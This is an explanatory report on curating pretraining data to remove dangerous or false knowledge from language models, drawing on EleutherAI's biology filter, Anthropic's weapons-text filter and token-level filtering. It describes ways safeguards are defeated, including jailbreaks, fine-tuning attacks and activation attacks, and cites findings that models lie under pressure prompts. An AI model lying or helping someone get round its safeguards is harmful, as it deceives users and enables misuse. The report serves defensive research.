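# Curating training data to reduce harmful or false beliefs in language models

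## What does a model take from its training data?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from its training data, a body of text (a corpus) drawn from web pages, scientific papers, computer code and similar sources. Data curation means deciding which text goes into that corpus and in what form. Developers mostly curate to improve quality, by removing duplicates, spam and garbled pages, but they can also curate for safety. For example, they may change the training text to try to produce a model that cannot explain how to make a virus spread more easily, or one that does not repeat the myth that flu vaccines give people the flu.

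### From raw text to assistant

Models read and write in tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word. During training, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The error on each token, called the loss, is

loss = −log p(next token | preceding text).

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, to reduce the loss on that text. It repeats this across the whole corpus.

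The training objective does not depend on whether text is true or safe. Whether a model trains on a virology textbook or an anti-vaccine forum, it gets better at predicting similar text. To predict the textbook well, however, it has to encode some virology, and this is how it learns facts. It can learn from even a small amount of text on a subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a 2019 model, was trained on English documents with only occasional snippets of French, yet users could get some basic French out of it.

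Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and timings along with the models. The first and longest stage, pretraining, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad text. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Finally, post-training turned the pretrained models into assistants through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (reward for good outputs). For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, including a day and a half of midtraining,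 and post-training took about nine days.

The imbalance is even greater when measured in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what the smaller model had been trained on by then.

Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, is the least settled of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its purpose as building skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning while keeping general competence. The stages overlap in practice. The Olmo team, for example,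 deliberately included instruction data, which is usually used in post-training, in its midtraining mix. Midtraining matters for curation because its data is small enough to inspect closely, and a developer can filter it differently from the bulk of the corpus.

### Why refusal leaves the knowledge in place

Most assistants decline dangerous requests because of post-training. Developers show the model examples of such requests being refused, and the weights shift until refusal becomes the likely output. The model doesn't have to forget the underlying facts, because the training loss falls as soon as refusal is probable, whether or not the weights still encode the answer. Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that post-training brings them out in a usable form or steers the model away from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*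 (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around capabilities that remain.

Two common ways to get past a model's trained refusals are jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid triggering them, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights so that the model stops refusing at all. Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which is called machine unlearning, but according to Rathi and Radford, current methods fail after an adversary fine-tunes the model for just a few steps. Researchers are therefore interested in acting earlier, on the training data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone build one, even if it never refuses.

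How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, users send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can monitor them, block some and patch the system later. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private hardware and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that a developer cannot recall weights after release and that downstream users can remove safeguards far more easily. Training such a model to refuse requests is therefore weak protection, because users can train the refusals away. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data curation "uniquely durable" because a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. It acknowledges that a user can still supply the missing information from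 outside, for example through a search tool.

Most developers of open-weight models do not release the training corpus or training code, so outsiders cannot check what a filter removed. Olmo 3 is one of a few "fully open" models whose developers release both.

### Knowledge, belief and conduct

Developers can curate training data to change what a model knows, what it treats as true, or how it behaves. Success at one may be only weak evidence of success at the others, so each needs its own test.

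A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of how a pathogen spreads needs evidence that the model cannot supply it. The natural test is an exam, on which a model that knows nothing should score about 25 percent if each question has four options. Since a realistic exam on weapons would itself be hazardous, and small research models would fail it anyway, researchers usually test proxy knowledge, which is harmless material close to the dangerous topic. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine (their forget domain) while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology (part of their retain domain). They measured the result by the model's loss on medical papers, by multiple-choice medical exams, and by free answers to health questions, which another model graded for relevance, coherence and correctness. They used more than one measure because some of their filters intervene directly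 on the loss for medical tokens, so a high loss there could overstate how much knowledge was removed.

A model can learn about a false claim, such as that flu vaccines cause flu, without believing it. A useful medical assistant should recognise this claim, since patients will bring it up, and deleting every mention of it from the training data would remove that knowledge. Developers usually want a model that recognises the claim and treats it as false.

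Researchers measure belief by looking for consistency. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) asks a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adds two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and records "no belief" if the responses conflict. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) also tests whether a belief affects related tasks. For example, it asks a model trained on the false claim that bakers cook cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checks whether the false temperature affects the result. It then challenges the model in debate, and uses probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) to see whether the model represents the false claim in the way it represents true ones.

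Researchers disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for what a model takes from its training data. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can represent something without meeting the requirements for being a belief. It therefore rejects as too simple the argument that models must have beliefs because they know facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is commonly defined as true, well-supported belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief, and allows that no state in a model may meet them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that even if models have degrees of confidence, current experiments may not measure them accurately.

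A more practical approach is to ask whether the word "belief" helps predict what a model will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They used some of the responses to infer the model's degree of belief about the case, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the remaining responses. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked those responses correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable, which is a reason for some caution in applying the word to curation experiments, many of which train small models from scratch.

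This report therefore uses "belief" operationally, to mean a model's measured and stable preference for treating a statement as true across wordings and tasks. The term implies no claim about inner experience. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses it similarly, where saying that a model believes a fact means only "that it behaves as if it does".

Conduct is what a model does with its knowledge and beliefs, for instance when it has a chance to deceive someone. Ren and colleagues test this by pairing the neutral questions with a pressure prompt, a realistic request, such as one for a press statement, in which a falsehood would serve the user's purpose. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the belief the model showed under neutral questioning, so honest mistakes are excluded. A high score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,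 is therefore evidence of accurate beliefs, not of honesty. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). Newer systems have since replaced those models, so the figures may not describe current ones, but they illustrate why a corpus that makes a model's beliefs more accurate may not improve its conduct.

### What a developer can do to a corpus

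The methods that later sections examine all come down to a few operations on text:

- To delete, the developer drops every document that a rule or a classifier flags.
- To mask, the developer keeps the document but hides the flagged tokens from the model, or skips them when computing the loss.
- To label, the developer leaves the text as it is and attaches a marker, such as a special token for toxic material, so that the model can learn to tell one kind of text from another.
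- To rewrite, the developer changes the wording, for example by turning "flu shots give you flu" into a sentence that reports the claim and corrects it.
- To add, the developer puts in new documents, often synthetic ones written by another model, or raises the share of a kind of text already present.
- To choose from scratch, the developer builds the corpus out of selected sources instead of cleaning up a crawl of the web.

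### Precision and recall

Deletion, masking and labelling all require finding the unwanted text first, usually with a classifier that scores each document and flags those above a threshold. Two measures of the classifier's performance are recall, the share of unwanted text it flags, and precision, the share of flagged text that is unwanted.

In an invented example, a corpus holds one million documents, of which 1,000 explain how to enhance a pathogen. At a low threshold, a classifier catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless documents. At a high threshold, it catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent.

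| Invented example | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents removed | 950 | 800 |
| Unwanted documents that stay | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless documents removed | 19,980 | 999 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| Precision | 4.5% | 44% |

At the low threshold, the filter wrongly discards 2 percent of harmless documents. Because harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones by 999 to 1, it discards about 21 harmless documents for each unwanted one it removes. The total loss is small, since 98 percent of the harmless text survives, but the errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier that screens for pathogen research will tend to wrongly flag vaccine trials and epidemiology, so the model may end up weak in the fields closest to the dangerous one.

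Where to set the threshold depends on which error the developer judges to be worse. A common default is to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as Rathi and Radford do in their main experiments. In the invented example, F1 is 0.09 at the low threshold and 0.57 at the high one, so maximising it would mean choosing the high threshold, which leaves four times as many dangerous documents in the corpus. A developer worried about weapons might well prefer the low threshold, especially since models may learn from only a few examples that the filter misses. Precision and recall also don't measure how much dangerous information a document contains, so a full laboratory protocol counts the same as a passing mention.

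### From toxicity to weapons

Filtering for harm began with toxic language. Rathi and Radford cite studies from 2019 onward on removing it from training data, and they also describe side effects. Unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deletion also removes good text, and some later work found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. In 2025 two groups, one of them EleutherAI and its partners, applied document filters to knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That November, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited evidence that filtering harmful topics from pretraining data could prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly, although it judged the technical safeguards for such models immature overall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global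 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), produced by a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, lists tools for filtering pretraining data among its research priorities, as a response to AI-made sexual abuse imagery. Most leading developers report some basic filtering, but EleutherAI found in 2025 that none described its method or how much text it removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining filter for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

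## How are dangerous documents filtered out, and what does the model then lack?

Developers publish so little about their filters that the fullest public account comes from a non-profit research group, EleutherAI. With the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, it built a filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. It trained language models from scratch with and without the filter, then released the models and the code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. The models share the same design and settings and differ only in their training text, so a large difference in their knowledge must come from the filter.

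### How the filter works

For examples of what to filter out, EleutherAI used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), an exam on proxy knowledge. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, comes with 24,453 research papers that contain this knowledge and 66,360 general biology papers for contrast.

The first stage is a blocklist of keywords. The team used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers (it held others back for testing) and to classify each term, taken alone, as relevant to biological risk or not. It kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. The remaining 6,178 terms range from the names of virus families to broad words such as "bioinformatics". A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, and 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents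 do.

Documents with two or more blocked terms can then go to a second stage, a classifier that scores whether text is proxy knowledge. The team made it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert labels covered journal papers, but dangerous knowledge might also appear in a lecture transcript or a news story, so the team had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added ordinary web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The threshold was very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the same two stages would have removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents.

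Keyword search takes almost no compute, and the classifier runs only on the small share of documents that the blocklist flags, so the whole pipeline added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

EleutherAI compared two main versions:

- The Strong Filter does without the classifier and deletes every document with two or more blocked terms. It removed 8.42 percent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in midtraining.
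- The Weak Filter treats pretraining in the same way but sends flagged midtraining documents to the classifier, which cuts the share removed there to 4.96 percent.

With the Weak Filter, the team also replaced the documents it removed with ones that contained blocked terms but that the classifier had cleared, including a good deal of harmless biology. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Otherwise, a filtered model might do worse on a biology exam simply because it was trained on less science of any kind.

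### What the filter caught

On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98 percent. Its precision was 58 percent on scientific papers and 44 percent once the test included web pages, which were hard cases because they came from text the blocklist had already flagged. But more than a third of the test documents were proxy documents, a far higher share than in any web crawl, so precision on the real corpus was probably much lower. EleutherAI did not measure precision there because labelling enough real documents is difficult, but it acknowledges that its filters probably have high false-positive rates.

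The team's random sample of documents that the Weak Filter removed from the midtraining data includes a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. Both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged all of them. Scientific papers made up most of the removed text, typically on biomedicine, public health or virology. They included a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease and a study of the blood cells of hepatitis B patients, which few people would call dangerous.

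### An exam that models can guess

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach the same total. The team put more science than usual into midtraining so that the unfiltered model would learn a fair amount of proxy knowledge, since they couldn't measure the effect of filtering if that model knew nothing. They trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments.

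Subject experts wrote the 1,273 four-option questions in WMDP-Bio. The questions cover topics such as virology with both peaceful and hostile uses, the genetic engineering of viruses, and the history of biological weapons.

A score on such an exam can be misleading, because test-takers can often find the right option without knowing the subject. For example, if three options read "it has no effect", "it always doubles" and "it stops completely", and the fourth reads "it rises slightly in most conditions, though less so when cold", most people would pick the fourth without seeing the question. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. It then gave three other language models only the answer options, and they scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three were right on 405 questions, nearly a third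 of the exam. If each had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20.

To correct for this, the team dropped the 405 questions, leaving 868 that it calls robust. It also ran a "cloze" version, in which the model is given each question without the options. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice. This makes guessing harder because the model cannot compare the options side by side. The team used this format for 1,076 of the questions, excluding those that depend on seeing the options, such as any with "all of the above".

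### What the filtered models lacked

| Score (percent) | No filter | Strong Filter | Weak Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, the 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP-Bio, robust questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

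The filtered models score at about chance on the cloze test and 9 or 10 points above chance on the robust questions. It is unclear from the scores alone whether that margin comes from remaining knowledge or from skill at guessing. Scores on the guessable questions fell by 24 points under the Strong Filter and 17 under the Weak Filter, which suggests that even spotting the likely option takes some knowledge of biology.

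The filtered models' poor scores are more likely due to missing subject knowledge than to the filter removing texts that teach a model how to take exams. EleutherAI tested this by giving the unfiltered and Weak Filter models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, which it first screened with its blocklist. Both models improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

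The Strong Filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the Weak Filter lowered it by almost nothing. The Weak Filter's higher average is almost entirely due to LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1 to 54.1 percent. Removing virology papers probably didn't cause that rise. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra exam practice, so they seem to change easily, and differences of a point or two in the average are weak evidence of a filter's effect.

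The team also tried the classifier in pretraining, both alone and together with midtraining. The average of the robust and cloze scores stayed between 29.9 and 31.0 percent across all four arrangements. Much of what the blocklist deletes on its own therefore seems to contribute little to the proxy knowledge. EleutherAI was surprised that deleting close to a tenth of the corpus did so little harm, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much. That conclusion rests on broad benchmarks, whose scores would barely change if the model lost knowledge of a speciality such as hepatitis research.

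### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

Circuit breaking is a post-training alternative to filtering, so it does not require training a new model. It adds small adjustable components at several layers of a finished network and trains them to leave the network's internal activity unchanged on harmless text, while pushing its activity on dangerous text in a direction unrelated to the original. This scrambles the model's processing when it meets the dangerous subject. EleutherAI also tested a version that trains against deliberate disturbances of that internal activity.

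Filtering and circuit breaking protect about equally well against a user who can only type prompts. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the cloze test. Circuit breaking also did better when the prompt included 16 solved questions as examples. Filtering did better on average when an algorithm searched for a string of text that would draw out correct answers.

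To test how the models hold up when an attacker can change their weights, EleutherAI fine-tuned each one on the WMDP proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This is a demanding test because the exam's questions came from papers in the same collection. Every model's exam score rose. The circuit-broken model was back at the level of an unprotected one after only a little of this training, while the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps or fewer, and EleutherAI bases its claim of a more than tenfold improvement over post-training methods on this comparison.

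The contrast was sharper after harmless fine-tuning. When the models were trained further on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no biothreat material, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident.

The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the Weak Filter model on the 80,000 filtered-out midtraining documents that the classifier had scored highest. For the same number of tokens, this restored less than the proxy papers did, especially on the cloze test. EleutherAI expects the difference would shrink for an attacker who had everything the filter removed.

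An attack that altered the filtered models' internal activity without retraining them was more effective than the team expected. It raised the models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. EleutherAI suspects that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would fit with the exam's weaknesses.

### How much protection is 10,000 steps?

300 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.05 percent of what the models were trained on. The longest attacks took 17 hours on two data-centre processors. EleutherAI points out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand, so needing more steps is a weak barrier. It describes the models as resistant to tampering but does not expect them to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data.

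It puts more weight on how hard that data is to get. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. This argument is plausible but untested, since nobody has established how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to what a model gains from it. The difficulty of getting the data also protects mainly against people who lack it. A state programme with its own biologists would already have the documents and the knowledge to choose among them.

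### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering keeps a model from learning the information in the removed documents, but the model can still understand that information when it appears in the prompt. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of proxy papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

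The result matters for any system that reads the web, although EleutherAI notes that the danger is limited because someone who can find the right document with a search tool could also read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the document is long or technical, because language models are good at explaining difficult text.

Circuit breaking partly addresses this weakness. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, and they held up better against example questions and direct changes to their internal activity. Adding deliberately false biology to the training text gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. No combination withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

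A developer that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to its advantage by training a model without the dual-use knowledge, keeping that knowledge in a separate database, and connecting the two only for users it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers. EleutherAI suggests this arrangement but did not build it.

Filtering was less successful against harmful conduct. EleutherAI attacked 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Compared with an unfiltered model, these models were only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and considerably easier to get to misbehave by putting examples in the prompt. The suggested reason is that a technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so deleting those documents removes it. A model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help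 with anything almost anywhere, because neither depends on a particular fact.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic with a broader target, text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting such text. They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered harmless science questions from MMLU, and a version of it without safety training answered harmful questions from WMDP.

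| Method | How it judges a document | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks it against written rules | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, scores it | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | A model trained on harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does | Lower |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, with harmful documents in the prompt instead of further training | Lower |
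| FastText | A very cheap classifier scores its words and word pairs | Lower |
| Named entities | A search measures how densely it mentions listed names | Not scored |

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They also tried combining it with each of two other filters. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier as a second check left the model slightly better at the harmful questions than no filtering did, even though that classifier had the top score in testing. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. A high F1 score on synthetic documents is evidently poor evidence that a filter will work on a real corpus. The team settled on the fine-tuned classifier alone.

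They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. At the threshold they selected, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 ± 0.4 percent to 30.8 ± 0.4 percent. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisier across thresholds.

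Chen and colleagues report this as a 33 percent relative reduction. The figure counts only the part of the score above the 25 percent that guessing would earn:

share kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model thus lost about one-third of its above-chance score. The absolute fall is 2.9 percentage points, or roughly three more wrong answers per hundred questions. Subtracting chance is reasonable because lucky guesses don't show knowledge, but dividing by only 8.7 points makes the result sensitive to small errors. If both accuracies moved by their 0.4-point margins in opposite directions, the reduction could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent.

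### Why the two effects differ in size

Applying the same formula to the EleutherAI results on all WMDP-Bio questions brings the two studies much closer together.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered | Fall in points | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, Strong Filter | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 | 46% |
| EleutherAI, Weak Filter | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |

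Most of the gap in points comes from the models' different scores before filtering. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by much more than that. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored nearly 28 points above chance, partly because the team had added extra science to its training data to raise its starting score.

Several other differences could explain what remains, though neither study tested them. EleutherAI chose to filter too much rather than too little, whereas Chen and colleagues picked a threshold at which no harmless ability suffered significantly. Biology papers full of technical vocabulary are probably easier to recognise than everything relevant to four kinds of weapon. EleutherAI also built its keyword list from the same collection of papers the exam was based on, so its filter matched the exam's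 content unusually well.

Chen and colleagues also used WMDP without removing the guessable questions, so some of their filtered model's remaining score may not reflect knowledge. Their unfiltered model scored below the 46 percent that a model can get on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer. The comparison is rough because their selection of questions may differ, but it suggests that the unfiltered model knew little about the subject and was also bad at guessing. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter removed, and recommend this as future work.

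### What a failed exam says about real danger

WMDP-Bio tests facts related to biological risk. Making a weapon would also take laboratory skill and practical judgement, and EleutherAI says that assessing a model's real capability may require testing how it interprets images or uses tools. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A low score is better evidence of safety, because someone who lacks the background knowledge will struggle with the harder steps, but the questions are harmless by design, so the test omits the most hazardous facts.

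The keyword list, the classifier's best examples, the fine-tuning attacks and the open-book questions all draw on the same collection of proxy papers. The filter could therefore remove the subjects those papers cover but miss others that a specialist would consider just as dangerous, and the exam might not reveal the omission. An exam written by different experts from different sources would better measure how much the models lack. The classifier was also trained only on English text, so it may miss dangerous documents in other languages.

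It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. The models tested had 6.9 billion parameters and no training as assistants, and EleutherAI calls for research on filtering at different scales. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that remains. The attacks also show only the minimum an adversary could achieve, because someone may find a stronger one.

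Even a filter that works perfectly protects only the model it was applied to. When EleutherAI ran its exam on other open-weight models of about the same size, all of them outscored its unfiltered model on the full set of questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72 percent on the full set, against 53 percent for the unfiltered model, and 65 percent against 43 on the robust questions. An attacker would have no reason to spend 17 hours retraining a filtered model when a more capable, unfiltered one was free to download.

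## Can knowledge be removed more finely than by whole documents?

A document filter keeps or deletes each text as a whole, which works badly when a text mixes subjects. Rathi and Radford measured how common this is in their training corpus, a selection of educational web pages. By their classifier's count, only about 23 percent of documents had no medical tokens, and 37 percent were more than one-tenth medical. Their document-level classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting these documents would discard about as much non-medical text as medical text and still leave medical passages scattered through the other documents.

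Researchers have tried two finer methods. Token-level filtering filters out single words and phrases and keeps the rest of the document. Gradient routing leaves the text unchanged but controls which of the model's weights it can change during training, so that the developer can later delete the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge.

### Filtering single tokens

In ordinary training, the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Token-level filtering restricts that sum to the tokens that the filter has not flagged:

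loss = −Σ kₜ log p(tokenₜ | preceding tokens)

Here kₜ is 1 for an ordinary token and 0 for a flagged one. A flagged token adds nothing to the loss, so training never adjusts the weights to predict it better.

Suppose the filter flags "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse parked outside and inserted the catheter before lunch". The model is still trained to predict "parked" and "lunch", but not "catheter". Rathi and Radford tried two versions of this. In the first, loss masking, the flagged words stay in the text as context for predicting "before lunch". The sentence remains coherent, but the model may still learn something about catheters from the words that tend to follow them. In the stricter version, which they call removal, a placeholder also replaces each flagged token. The model then never receives the flagged words, but the text has gaps.

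### Where the labels come from

Both versions need a label for every token, and token labels are much harder to get than document labels. A list of words isn't enough, because "virus" can be a medical term in one sentence and a computer security term in the next.

Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable topic. One in their set responded to references to health and medical information, and another to research on a single drug. The labelling had three steps:

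1. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, with about 16,000 features. One Claude model described what each feature responds to, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After they dropped unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly (four standard deviations above average).
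3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This is how "insert the" gets the same label as "catheter".

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers labelled only a sample and trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens. The classifier is a simple probe on top of a 224-million-parameter language model. Half of that model reads the text forwards and the other half backwards, so the probe can use the words on both sides of a token. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, the larger general-purpose model that EleutherAI fine-tuned for its document filter. Both scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

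A developer may not find good autoencoder features for a subject like weapons design, so Rathi and Radford also trained classifiers on labels that Claude assigned to whole sentences or documents. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those based on autoencoder features, although the gap grew with model size.

### Medicine out, biology in

Rathi and Radford aimed to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They counted diagnosis, treatment, virology and human physiology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or pregnancy. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, and at each size compared no filter, a document filter and the two kinds of token filter.

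To test whether filtering tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents, the researchers varied how much the filters removed, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered models. They kept more of the neighbouring knowledge for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

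The headline result is a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000-fold for the largest model under token removal, against about 30-fold for document filtering. The slowdown compares two amounts of training compute:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

If the filtered model took 7,000 units of compute to train, it predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that took one unit. Under document filtering, the comparable unfiltered model would have taken about 233 units. The researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters instead of 1.8 billion. The 30-fold reduction from document filtering corresponds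 to a model with about 330 million.

There are three reasons not to take the 7,000 figure too literally. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so by this arithmetic the figure depends on extrapolating the trend beyond the unfiltered models that were trained. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large multiple of compute. Finally, the test text is full of medical terms that the filtered model was never trained to predict, so some of its high loss may reflect missing vocabulary.

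Exam scores support the result but show a smaller difference between the methods. On questions from Indian and American medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance, whether filtered by token or by document. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered model on the American questions and on the medical part of MMLU. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

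The missing knowledge is easier to see in free-form answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly said contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking said bullying, peer pressure and social media. Claude judged answers from token-filtered models correct 10 or 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's (the paper gives both figures). Document filtering had a smaller effect. Fluent but false answers about botulism wouldn't help a poisoner but could mislead a patient, so a developer would also want the model to decline such questions.

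### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Earlier work on toxic language suggested that a model needs to know about a subject to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then giving them new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

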